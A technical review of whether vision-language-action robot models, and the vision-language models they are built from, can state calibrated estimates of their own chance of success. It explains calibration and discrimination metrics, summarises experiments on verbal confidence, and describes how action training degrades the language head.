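# Can a robot model state its own chance of success after being trained to act?

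## Robot models built from vision-language models, and how success predictions are scored

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs motor commands. Suppose a person tells a robot arm running a VLA to put a wine bottle on a rack and, before the arm moves, asks how likely it is to succeed. A trustworthy answer, such as "about 60%", would help the person decide whether to let the arm try or move the bottle by hand.

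Most VLAs start out as vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. A VLM can at least answer the question about the bottle, though its answer may be unreliable. Engineers then train the VLM on robot data until it produces movements. Can the resulting robot model, or the VLM it came from, state in words or numbers how likely the robot is to succeed, and are those statements good enough to act on? No published experiment seems to have asked an action-trained model for its chance of success and compared its answers with the results of its own attempts, so the evidence has to come from experiments that each cover part of the question.

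Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, computed a confidence score from a robot model's action outputs while it attempted the bottle task in simulation. In one episode the arm knocked the bottle over and never recovered, and in another it succeeded, but the score before the first movement was in the lowest tenth both times. In a third episode the score started high, and the arm still failed to set the bottle down securely. These episodes are hand-picked, but they illustrate that a score that is easy to compute may have little to do with whether the robot succeeds.

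### From answering questions to moving an arm

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a small projector converts those lists into the format a language model uses for words, and a large language model processes the image and question together. The language model's output layer, called the language head, converts the network's last internal state into a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, called tokens. The model answers a question, such as whether the bottle is upright, by repeatedly picking a token based on these probabilities and adding it to the text.

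*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained vision-language models (VLMs) to output robot commands and named the resulting category "vision-language-action" models (VLAs). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes this design as the standard one since then. Roboticists call the VLM inside a VLA its backbone. Most backbones are fairly small, with two to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026). One reason to keep them small is speed. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran in the cloud and produced only one to three commands a second.

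The training data are demonstrations. A person usually steers the robot by remote control while a computer records what the cameras saw, what the instruction was and how the arm moved. Training then minimises an imitation loss, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write in its equivalent form as a quantity to maximise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

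Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (images and joint positions), $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the short sequence of actions the demonstrator took next, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to those actions. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the demonstrator's actions.

This formula does not include success. The model learns which movement usually follows a given view, but it gets no signal about whether the movement led to a bottle on a rack. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) calls this a training mismatch. Data selection can make it worse. For the last stage of training π0.5, Black and colleagues kept only successful robot episodes, and a model cannot learn from that data what precedes a failure. RT-2 is a small exception because its vocabulary includes a "terminate" command, which the policy should issue when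 it has completed the task. But the policy also learns this command by imitation, and issuing it at the end of an attempt does not help someone who wants to know the chance of success beforehand.

### Action tokens and action experts

VLAs differ in how they output commands, which matters here because the language head would have to produce any estimate of success.

RT-2 outputs robot commands through its language head. Brohan and colleagues divided each continuous dimension of movement (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper) into 256 bins, so that a command becomes a short string of integers. They assigned each bin to a token in the existing vocabulary, and for one of their two backbones they overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. They also kept web data, such as visual question answering, in the training mix. The model can output only action tokens on robot prompts,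 but it can use its full vocabulary on ordinary vision-language prompts.

The open-source OpenVLA uses the same action encoding but not the mix of training data. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes overwriting the last 256 tokens of a seven-billion-parameter VLM's vocabulary with action tokens, then training the model on 970,000 robot demonstrations, going through the data 27 times. The developers computed the loss on action tokens only. The model still uses its language head at every step, but no example in this training rewarded it for producing a word. How much language ability remains has to be measured, and the decline can be severe.

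The other design attaches a separate network, the action expert, that produces the movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, added a 300-million-parameter expert to a three-billion-parameter VLM called PaliGemma. The expert works by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a usable action in small steps. During training, the computer blends a demonstrated chunk of 50 actions $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction $u$ that leads from the noise to the real actions:

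$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o_t) - u \rVert^2$$

When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps along its predicted directions, producing smooth, continuous movement at up to 50 commands a second. The training loss applies to the expert's outputs and provides no training target for the language head. Training still changes the backbone, so the language head receives internal states that it was not trained to use.

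A later version, π0.5, is again trained to produce text. Its loss adds next-token prediction to flow matching, and its training mix includes question answering and image captioning to preserve the model's ability to predict text. When controlling a robot, the model first generates a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then generates the movement for it. This text describes what to do next but doesn't estimate the chance of success.

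*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a variant of OpenVLA that replaces the language model's output layer with a small network for continuous actions. The variant therefore can't answer questions unless someone restores that layer.

Zollo and Zemel write that current VLAs lack a robust text interface and so "cannot be expected to" answer questions about their own confidence. They did not test this. It seems a fair guess for OpenVLA, but it is less obvious for RT-2 or π0.5, whose training included answering questions.

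### What a good estimate would have to match

Most of the relevant experiments use LIBERO, a simulation benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks, each with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). The simulator scores success automatically by checking whether every goal condition holds, for instance that the bottle is on the rack.

Let $Y = 1$ if an attempt, or rollout, ends in success and $Y = 0$ if it fails. The quantity to estimate is

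$$P(Y = 1 \mid o_{1:t}, \ell, \pi)$$

the probability of eventual success given the observations so far, the instruction and the particular policy $\pi$ that is driving the robot. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, use this definition both before execution, when only the first observation exists, and during it. The estimate should move as the attempt unfolds. Once the bottle lies in pieces on the floor, the right answer is zero, however smoothly the arm carries on.

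The probability of success is conditioned on $\pi$ because different models can succeed at different rates on the same task. In Zollo and Zemel's tests on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 53% of attempts and UniVLA, another model, succeeded in 93% with the same tasks and instructions. An observer who judges only how hard a task looks would give both models the same chance of success, and would be far off for at least one of them.

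Success depends just as much on circumstances. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. When they moved the target object more than 0.2 units from its usual place, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero. A robot that had learned to answer "95%" from its record on the standard benchmark would still give that answer after the object was moved, with no justification.

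### Calibration and discrimination

A model's success estimates can be good in two separate ways. They can match the actual success rate, and they can be higher for attempts that succeed than for attempts that fail.

The match is called calibration. Writing $C$ for the stated estimate, a perfectly calibrated robot satisfies

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

so that among all the attempts to which it gives 80%, four in five succeed. Nobody can verify this exactly from a finite number of attempts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the departure from it by sorting the estimates into $M$ bins and comparing, in each bin $B_m$, the average estimate with the observed success rate. The weighted average gap is the expected calibration error (ECE):

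$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average estimate}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Small samples inflate ECE. Zollo and Zemel spread 500 attempts over 12 bins, about 42 in each. Even if the predicted and true success rates in a bin are both 80%, chance alone will put the observed rate about five percentage points off on average. An ECE of 0.05 from such a test is therefore hard to distinguish from perfect calibration.

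The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the estimate $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A forecaster minimises its expected score by stating the true probability, so overstating or understating it raises the expected score. Estimates that separate good attempts from bad ones also lower the score.

That separation is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In plain terms, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. With $N_+$ successes and $N_-$ failures,

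$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\right]$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

Three imaginary robots each make 100 attempts and succeed in 70. Robot A predicts a 70% chance of success before every attempt. Robot B predicts 90% before 60 of its attempts, of which 54 succeed, and 40% before the other 40, of which 16 succeed. Robot C sorts its attempts into the same two groups as B, but its predictions are far too low, at 50% for the first group and 10% for the second.

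| Robot | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

B's AUROC comes from 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher estimate in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the two estimates are equal in 708. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 ≈ 0.79.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's predictions help a person decide when to take over. Someone who takes over whenever the predicted chance of success is below 50% would handle 40 attempts and leave the other 60 to B, which would fail at six of them. With A, the same person has no reason to treat one attempt differently from another, so they would either do all 100 by hand or let the robot try them all and fail 30 times.

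C does worst on two of the three scores, but it is still more useful than A once there is a record of its past attempts. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to past estimates and outcomes, would turn C's estimates of 50% and 10% into 90% and 40%. Rescaling can't help A, because A gives the same estimate every time.

Scores from real models also need to be compared with the score of a constant forecast. Zollo and Zemel tested 22 combinations of model and task suite. They took each model's estimated chance of success to be the average probability of the action tokens it chose before its first movement. UniVLA's Brier score on the LIBERO-Spatial suite was 0.064, much lower than B's 0.15, but UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of those attempts, and always forecasting 97.2% would have scored 0.027. OpenVLA scored 0.398 on LIBERO-10, against 0.249 for the equivalent constant forecast. The constant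 forecast scored better in all 22 combinations. It requires knowing the success rate in advance, but any robot owner can get a rough rate by counting successes.

Part of that deficit is poor calibration, which rescaling could fix, but the poor discrimination is more worrying. Godwin ran OpenVLA on 100 held-out LIBERO-10 configurations and ranked the attempts by a similar score, the probability of the least certain action token averaged over the steps so far. With 58 successes and 42 failures, the AUROC was 0.45, which is not statistically different from chance.

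## What counts as a model stating its own chance of success

A stated success estimate is a probability such as "about 60%", or a verbal rating such as "likely", that a robot model produces through its language head when someone asks whether its own attempt will succeed. OpenVLA's action-token probabilities come from the same head, but they don't count as stated estimates because each one concerns only the next small movement. In Godwin's test, they ranked attempts no better than chance.

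### Signals that are easy to mistake for a stated estimate

Action-token probabilities could reasonably stand in for a stated chance of success, because a policy tends to give its chosen movements high probability in familiar situations, and attempts in those situations tend to go well. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA's score, based on these probabilities, through 500 simulated attempts on each of three LIBERO suites. The average scores of successful and failed attempts moved apart until about halfway through, then came together again near the end, when success and failure should be easiest to tell apart.

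Their explanation is that the next movement may be obvious even when the task is already lost. After smashing the bottle, the policy may still be nearly certain about its next movement, such as drawing the arm back. Averaging the scores from all steps so far moved failed attempts lower in the ranking, but their scores were still far too high. Even the lowest-scoring group had a high average score, though its attempts almost never succeeded.

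The score can also be too low. Suppose the arm can pass a glass on the left or the right, and the demonstrators chose each route half the time. Each first movement then gets a probability near 50%, even if both routes always work. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes the same problem in text. A claim can be worded in many ways, so each wording may have a low probability even if the claim is almost certainly true.

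A probe is a small predictor trained on the network's internal activations. Its score doesn't count as the model stating its own chance of success, because the probe has its own parameters and bypasses the language head. The probe can therefore be accurate even if the model gives useless answers when asked.

A judgment from a different model, such as a VLM that watches the robot's camera feed, does not count as the robot model stating its own chance of success, even if it is given in words. This is true even of the VLM from which the robot model was built, because action training changed the weights and the original VLM has no information about how the resulting policy moves unless someone supplies it.

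### Four questions about one attempt

"Can you put the bottle on the rack?" could mean several things, and the right answers can differ within a single attempt. For example, a robot might often fumble its first grasp but rarely drop a bottle once it has a firm grip.

| Question | When someone asks | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction possible at all? | Before the attempt | Yes, the rack has a free slot within reach |
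| Will this policy succeed? | Before the attempt | 30%, because most first grasps fail |
| Is the attempt on course? | Halfway through | 85%, because the arm is holding the bottle firmly above the rack |
| Did it succeed? | After the attempt | No, the bottle rolled off the rack |

Whether the instruction is possible depends on the scene and the robot's body, but not on the policy. It is possible if some policy $\pi'$ could carry it out:

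$$\max_{\pi'} P(Y=1 \mid o_1, \ell, \pi') > 0$$

The chance of success before and during an attempt depends on the policy driving the arm. An arm can make progress without being on course to succeed. For example, one that has completed nine tenths of its movement with a broken bottle in its gripper has no chance of success. Once the attempt is over and the result is visible, the policy no longer matters, and any model that can see the rack could judge whether the attempt succeeded.

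Mixing these questions in one test can make a model look better than it is. For example, a test might have 100 instructions, of which 50 are impossible because the object is missing, and the robot might succeed in 30 of the other 50. A model that gives a 0% chance whenever the object is missing and 60% otherwise has an AUROC of 0.86 on the whole test. Its AUROC on the 50 possible instructions is only 0.5, because it gives the same estimate for attempts that succeed and attempts that fail.

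### Ways of asking

The most direct way to get a model to state its chance of success is to ask for a percentage: "Give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that you will get the bottle onto the rack." This is hard for the language head, which has to answer in text instead of action tokens, keep to the format, and produce numbers that rise and fall with the real chance of success.

Written numbers are also coarse, because a model may use only a few of them. One remedy is to read the probabilities of all the possible numbers, not just the one the model writes. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, ask VLMs for a score from 0 to 10 and compute the expected value

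$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\, P(C=c)$$

where $P(C=c)$ is the probability the head gives to the score $c$. If it gives 50% to "8", 30% to "6" and 20% to "3", the written answer would be 8, but the expected value is 0.64. Two attempts that both get a written 8 can therefore still receive different estimates.

A verbal scale offers a fixed list of phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The head only has to choose one, but someone has to turn the phrases into probabilities. Ordinary usage is a poor guide. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Counting how often the model was right when it used each phrase is safer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two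 approaches for GPT-3.5 on science questions. The calibration error was 0.166 with probabilities from a survey of 123 people and 0.064 with probabilities from the model's own record. A robot's owner could similarly record how often the robot succeeds when its model says "likely".

It is also possible to ask a yes-or-no question and ignore the text the model would generate. The computer reads the head's raw scores $z$ for the two words at the position where the answer would begin, and compares them:

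$$\hat{p} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Comparing the scores of "yes" and "no" requires the least from the head, because both words still have scores even if action training has made an action token the most probable output. The formula always returns a number between 0 and 1, even when both words have become extremely improbable and the difference between them is noise, so a plausible $\hat{p}$ is not evidence that the head still works.

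The last approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the output, and measure how often the answers agree. If the model says "yes" seven times out of ten, the estimate is 70%. When the model answers with only yes or no, this is a noisy version of comparing the two words' probabilities, with a typical error of about 14 percentage points at ten repeats. Repeated asking is more informative when the model reasons before answering, since the reasoning can differ each time. The head has to produce usable text on every repeat.

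Researchers usually estimate a language model's confidence by repeating the task and checking whether the model gives the same answer. A robot would have to attempt the task ten times, and it could break the bottle before producing an estimate. Zollo and Zemel make this point about physical robots. Instead, they reworded the instruction 20 times, averaged the resulting action-token scores and had the robot carry out only the original instruction. This cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, but the result is still an action-token score.

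### What language models can say about their own answers

Much of this work goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a 52-billion-parameter model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With 20 examples, it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

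They also tried to predict success before the model had answered, which is closer to the robot's situation. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task that was not in the training data. It rose to 0.85 on that task when they added it to the training.

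P(IK), however, is a score from an extra output layer, not an estimate the model states. Kadavath and colleagues first tried training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in percentages, but switched to the output layer after seeing no major gain in early experiments. They also point out that a model trained to produce P(IK) might learn how hard a question is in general, not whether it can answer the question itself.

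Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's answer and a confidence level. The level was GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem, so an easy sum in a hard category got a low one. On a different set of problems, each with several correct answers, the stated levels had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for the best constant forecast from the training data. On multiplication and division, the stated levels scored 0.155, about the same as the constant forecast's 0.153.

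Tian and colleagues found that chat models could do something similar without special training. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely than other methods did, with a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for agreement across ten answers and 0.164 for the true-or-false method. Asking for four candidate answers with a probability for each lowered the error to 0.054. But the stated probabilities were hardly any better than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.879 against 0.869 on a measure of how accurate the most confident answers are.

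*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well language models assess themselves, concludes that their ability to tell their correct answers from their mistakes is still generally weak to moderate. The survey also separates two ways a stated confidence can go wrong. It can fail to match how often the model is right, and it can fail to match the uncertainty inside the model, for example when the model's answers vary from one try to the next but its wording stays firm.

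### Stated confidence in vision-language models

Images make most models' stated confidence even less reliable. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to reason step by step, give an answer and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. They compared instruction-following models, models trained to reason in text, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that can also work with the image while reasoning. The questions covered images, video, facts and mathematics. In one setting, they put the whole question inside the image. In another, they gave the models the same problems from the IsoBench benchmark once as images and once as text.

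| Model | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro (image questions) | ECE on MMMU-Pro | ECE on IsoBench, pictures | ECE on IsoBench, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 0.467 | 0.284 |

For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy plus ECE equals average stated confidence. On MMMU-Pro, this average is about 88% for the smallest model in the table and between 93% and 97% for the other three apart from o3. The accuracy of these four models varies much more, from 39% to 70%, so much of the difference in their calibration comes from how often they are wrong. o3 is the only exception, and Xuan and colleagues cannot explain why because OpenAI has not published enough about how it works.

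Most robot backbones are smaller than even the 7B model, so its row is the most relevant. Prompting helped it only a little. Xuan and colleagues first asked it to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description, and only then to solve the problem. This reduced its calibration error on IsoBench pictures from 0.467 to 0.424.

Training helps more. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a VLM to state one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning, then combines them with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45 instead of 0.6. A robot version would need a third confidence for the movement itself, since a robot can see the bottle correctly, plan correctly and still drop it.

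Yang and colleagues tested this method on a model with four billion parameters, about the size of a robot backbone. Averaged over ten benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.432 to 0.116 and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76. To check whether the stated confidence depended on the model's own work, they hid its description, reasoning and answer before it gave its confidence. The average stated confidence hardly changed, and for the trained model it rose slightly. The trained model also wrote phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its responses, but its confidence did not systematically fall afterwards.

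The improvement in AUROC therefore seems to come mostly from recognising hard questions, and much less from noticing mistakes. This may be good enough before the robot moves, when it has only the scene and the instruction to go on. It would be a serious weakness halfway through an attempt, when the useful evidence is what the arm has just done.

### From an answer to a physical attempt

When a VLM rates its answer to a question, the answer is already right or wrong, but when a robot model estimates its chance of success before moving, the outcome may not be settled yet. A slightly different grip or a little less friction can turn a success into a failure from apparently the same starting position. The correct estimate may therefore be 60%, however well the model sees the scene. Measuring this probability takes many attempts from the same start, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real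 robot.

Small risks also add up over a long task. If a task has five stages and the robot completes each one 90% of the time, it finishes all five in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of attempts, unless it can recover from mistakes. A model that bases its estimate on how easy each stage looks will greatly overestimate its chance of success.

Another problem is that a robot model's output isn't text. A language model can reread its answer, but a robot model produces action tokens or the numbers from an action expert, and ordinary text training doesn't teach the language head whether those numbers amount to a good grasp. Text from the web also doesn't describe which objects this particular policy tends to drop. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-3. It does better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at simple arithmetic, so it cannot learn its own weak spots by imitating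 how confident people are.

The closest existing tests involve software agents, which, like robots, take many steps before anyone knows whether they have succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines P(IS), "probability that I succeed", as the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available so far. The researchers asked three leading models of the time for this probability on 100 programming tasks. A fresh copy of the agent's model made the estimate before, during or after the attempt.

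After reviewing its finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but only 35% of its attempts had succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Reviewing the code also did not help the models rank successes above failures. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the review and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the model more confident, while a bare task description prompts it to consider what could go wrong.

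The estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually fell during the attempt, but they fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked. The researchers asked the working agent itself after every step, rather than a fresh copy, which may explain part of the difference. Only four of the ten models they tested ranked their attempts by chance of success significantly more accurately at the end than after the first step.

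Rescaling can correct such estimates when they are too high or too low overall. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the after-the-fact estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58. A robot's owner would get a fair idea of the overall success rate from the corrected estimates, but little help in deciding which attempts to stop. These agents also had advantages that a robot model lacks. They were much larger than a typical robot backbone, worked on text tasks, and had not been retrained to output movements.

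## How training on actions damages a model's language output

A robot model must be able to produce words to state its chance of success, and action training often destroys this ability. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked π0.5 to describe pictures of scenes such as tabletops and kitchens, and its replies included "Wood Wood Wood" and "Robot Bot Bot". PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0.5, described the same pictures in full sentences. The damage has several causes, and which ones apply depends on the robot model's design.

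### Action tokens compete with words

Many VLAs turn rarely used text tokens into action tokens. OpenVLA does this, and so does π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens instead of using an action expert. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe it as the most common way to handle actions. Losing the old tokens hardly matters, because ordinary answers almost never contain them. The bigger problem is that the new action tokens compete with every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the head's raw scores $z_k$, called logits, into a probability for each token $k$:

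$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so a very high logit for an action token leaves almost nothing for the words.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone asks a robot model whether it will get the bottle onto the rack. For the first token of its answer, the model gives "yes" a logit of 5, "no" a logit of 4 and one action token a logit of 12. All other tokens have negligible probabilities.

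| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability if only "yes" and "no" count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 5 | 0.09% | 73% |
| "no" | 4 | 0.03% | 27% |
| Action token | 12 | 99.88% | – |

"Yes" and "no" together get about 0.1% of the probability, so a model answering freely will produce an action token nearly every time and a word only about once in 800 tries. Restricting the choice to the two words still gives "yes" 73%, because this figure depends only on the difference between their logits. Logits of −15 and −16 would also give 73%, though both words would be about 500 million times less likely.

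We therefore can't tell from the 73% alone whether the head still works. Action training may have raised only the logits of action tokens, leaving the gap between "yes" and "no" unchanged from the original VLM. Or it may also have disturbed the logits of the words, making the gap arbitrary. If "no" had ended up at 6 instead of 4, the same calculation would give "yes" 27%.

### The loss rewards only actions

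Action training gives the model no reason to keep the gap between "yes" and "no" meaningful. For a demonstrated action token $a$, training minimises $L = -\log p_a$. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}(k = a)$$

For a word, the slope equals the word's current probability, which is always positive, so training pushes the word's logit down. The push is strong at first, when the model still gives words high probability, and weakens as they become improbable. When the probability of "yes" has fallen to 0.09%, the push is about a thousandth of what it would be near 100%. The words then barely affect the loss. As the weights keep changing to improve the movements, the logits of "yes" and "no" can move apart or reverse their order without any correction.

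A model could in principle learn to output action tokens on robot prompts and words everywhere else, but nothing teaches it to do so unless its training also includes questions answered in words. RT-2's training included such questions, and OpenVLA's did not.

### Robot data rarely requires reading

Robot demonstrations also contain much less language than the web data that VLMs learn from. They pair short commands with a limited number of scenes, and the command can often be predicted from the scene alone. If every picture of a closed cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, a model can learn the movement without using the instruction.

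Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on what the model can learn from the words:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$ once the model has seen the scene $v$. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If the scene determines the instruction, the right side is zero, and the instruction adds no information that could improve the predicted movements.

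To see how often this happens, they trained a robot model without showing it any instructions. On three LIBERO suites, it did almost as well as a model trained with instructions, with success rates of 90.2% against 97.8%, 99.6% against 98.8%, and 86.0% against 92.0%. On LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share the same scene, it succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts, compared with 97.4% for the model trained with instructions. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the gap was again small, at about 45% without instructions and 48% with them.

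These results show that most of the tasks don't require reading. An ordinary robot model still uses its instructions, since the 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal would be impossible otherwise. But a model that rarely needs the words gets little practice with them, and the demonstrations it trains on contain only commands, with no questions such as "How likely are you to succeed?"

Adding text to the training is not enough if the text is just as narrow. Lian and colleagues also trained a version that had to predict the instruction from the picture. It could still write fluently, but it tended to give robot commands. In reply to a question about large language models, it wrote a command to pick up some broccoli and put it next to a brush. In reply to another question, it wrote that "VLA is a blue cloth". A model like this might respond to a question about its chance of success in fluent English that is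 unrelated to the question.

### Action experts change the backbone too

In a model with a separate action expert, words don't have to compete with action tokens. Training can still damage its language, because the error in the predicted movement flows back through the expert into the backbone. If $h$ stands for the backbone's internal states, $\phi$ for its parameters, $v$ for the expert's output and $u$ for the correct direction, the gradient for one training example is

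$$\nabla_\phi L = 2\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top}(v - u)$$

A new expert starts with random weights, so the middle factor, which translates errors in the movement into changes to the backbone, is essentially random. The error $v - u$ is also large at first. The first updates therefore push the backbone in arbitrary directions and can disrupt what it learned from web data before the expert has learned anything useful.

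However, the damage can occur without a new expert. π0-FAST doesn't have one, and it still loses its language ability. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PriorVLA*, fine-tuned all of π0.5 on robot tasks. Its expert had already been through large-scale robot training, but the fine-tuned model still gave unreadable answers.

Freezing the VLM would prevent the damage, but in the same work it cut the success rate on six simulated two-armed tasks from 66.2% to 35.3%. Developers therefore have a good reason to let action training change the VLM, even if the model loses its language ability.

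Once action training has changed the backbone, the language head may no longer work well with its internal states. The head computes its logits by multiplying the last internal state $h$ by a matrix $W$, so $z = Wh$. If action training changes the state to $h + \delta$, each logit shifts by the corresponding entry of $W\delta$, and a loss on the expert's movements alone doesn't penalise that shift.

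The deepest layers, those closest to the head, seem to change the most. Aissi and colleagues compared the weights of PaliGemma with those of π0-FAST and π0.5 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest ones.

Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, tested what happens when training includes no loss on words. They attached a new action network to PaliGemma 2, a later version of PaliGemma, and trained the whole model on 523 hours of robot demonstrations. The action network read its input from the last four layers of the VLM, just below the language head. After training, they detached the VLM and gave it standard tests of image understanding.

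On GQA, a set of questions about objects in photographs and how they relate, the model's score fell from 31.68 to 0.06. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it fell from 24% to 3%. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 3% means the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers, right or wrong. Lin and colleagues describe the model as "losing all ability to generate language". The experiment can't separate the effect of the new network's early gradients from that of the neglected head, because both were present.

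Lian and colleagues found similar damage in a model with a different backbone, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and a separate action network. It produced gibberish even when the prompt contained only text. Given a mathematics problem, it began with a relevant phrase about differentiating the terms together, then repeated itself meaninglessly. The model had no ordinary action tokens that could have displaced the words, so the damage must come from changes to the backbone or a mismatch between the backbone and the head.

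### How much language the models lost

Aissi and colleagues provide the most direct before-and-after comparison. They gave PaliGemma and two robot models built on it three tasks: answering general questions about pictures (VQAv2), captioning images, and answering questions about scenes in a robot setting (EQA). ROUGE-L measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The last row gives the range of success rates on three LIBERO suites.

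| Test | PaliGemma | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 accuracy | 53.8% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Captions (ROUGE-L) | 33.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| EQA, state of objects | 44.4% | 15.5% | 8.8% |
| EQA, spatial questions | 21.7% | 5.7% | 0% |
| EQA, recognising attributes | 32.4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| LIBERO success rate | 0% | 70–88% | 88–96% |

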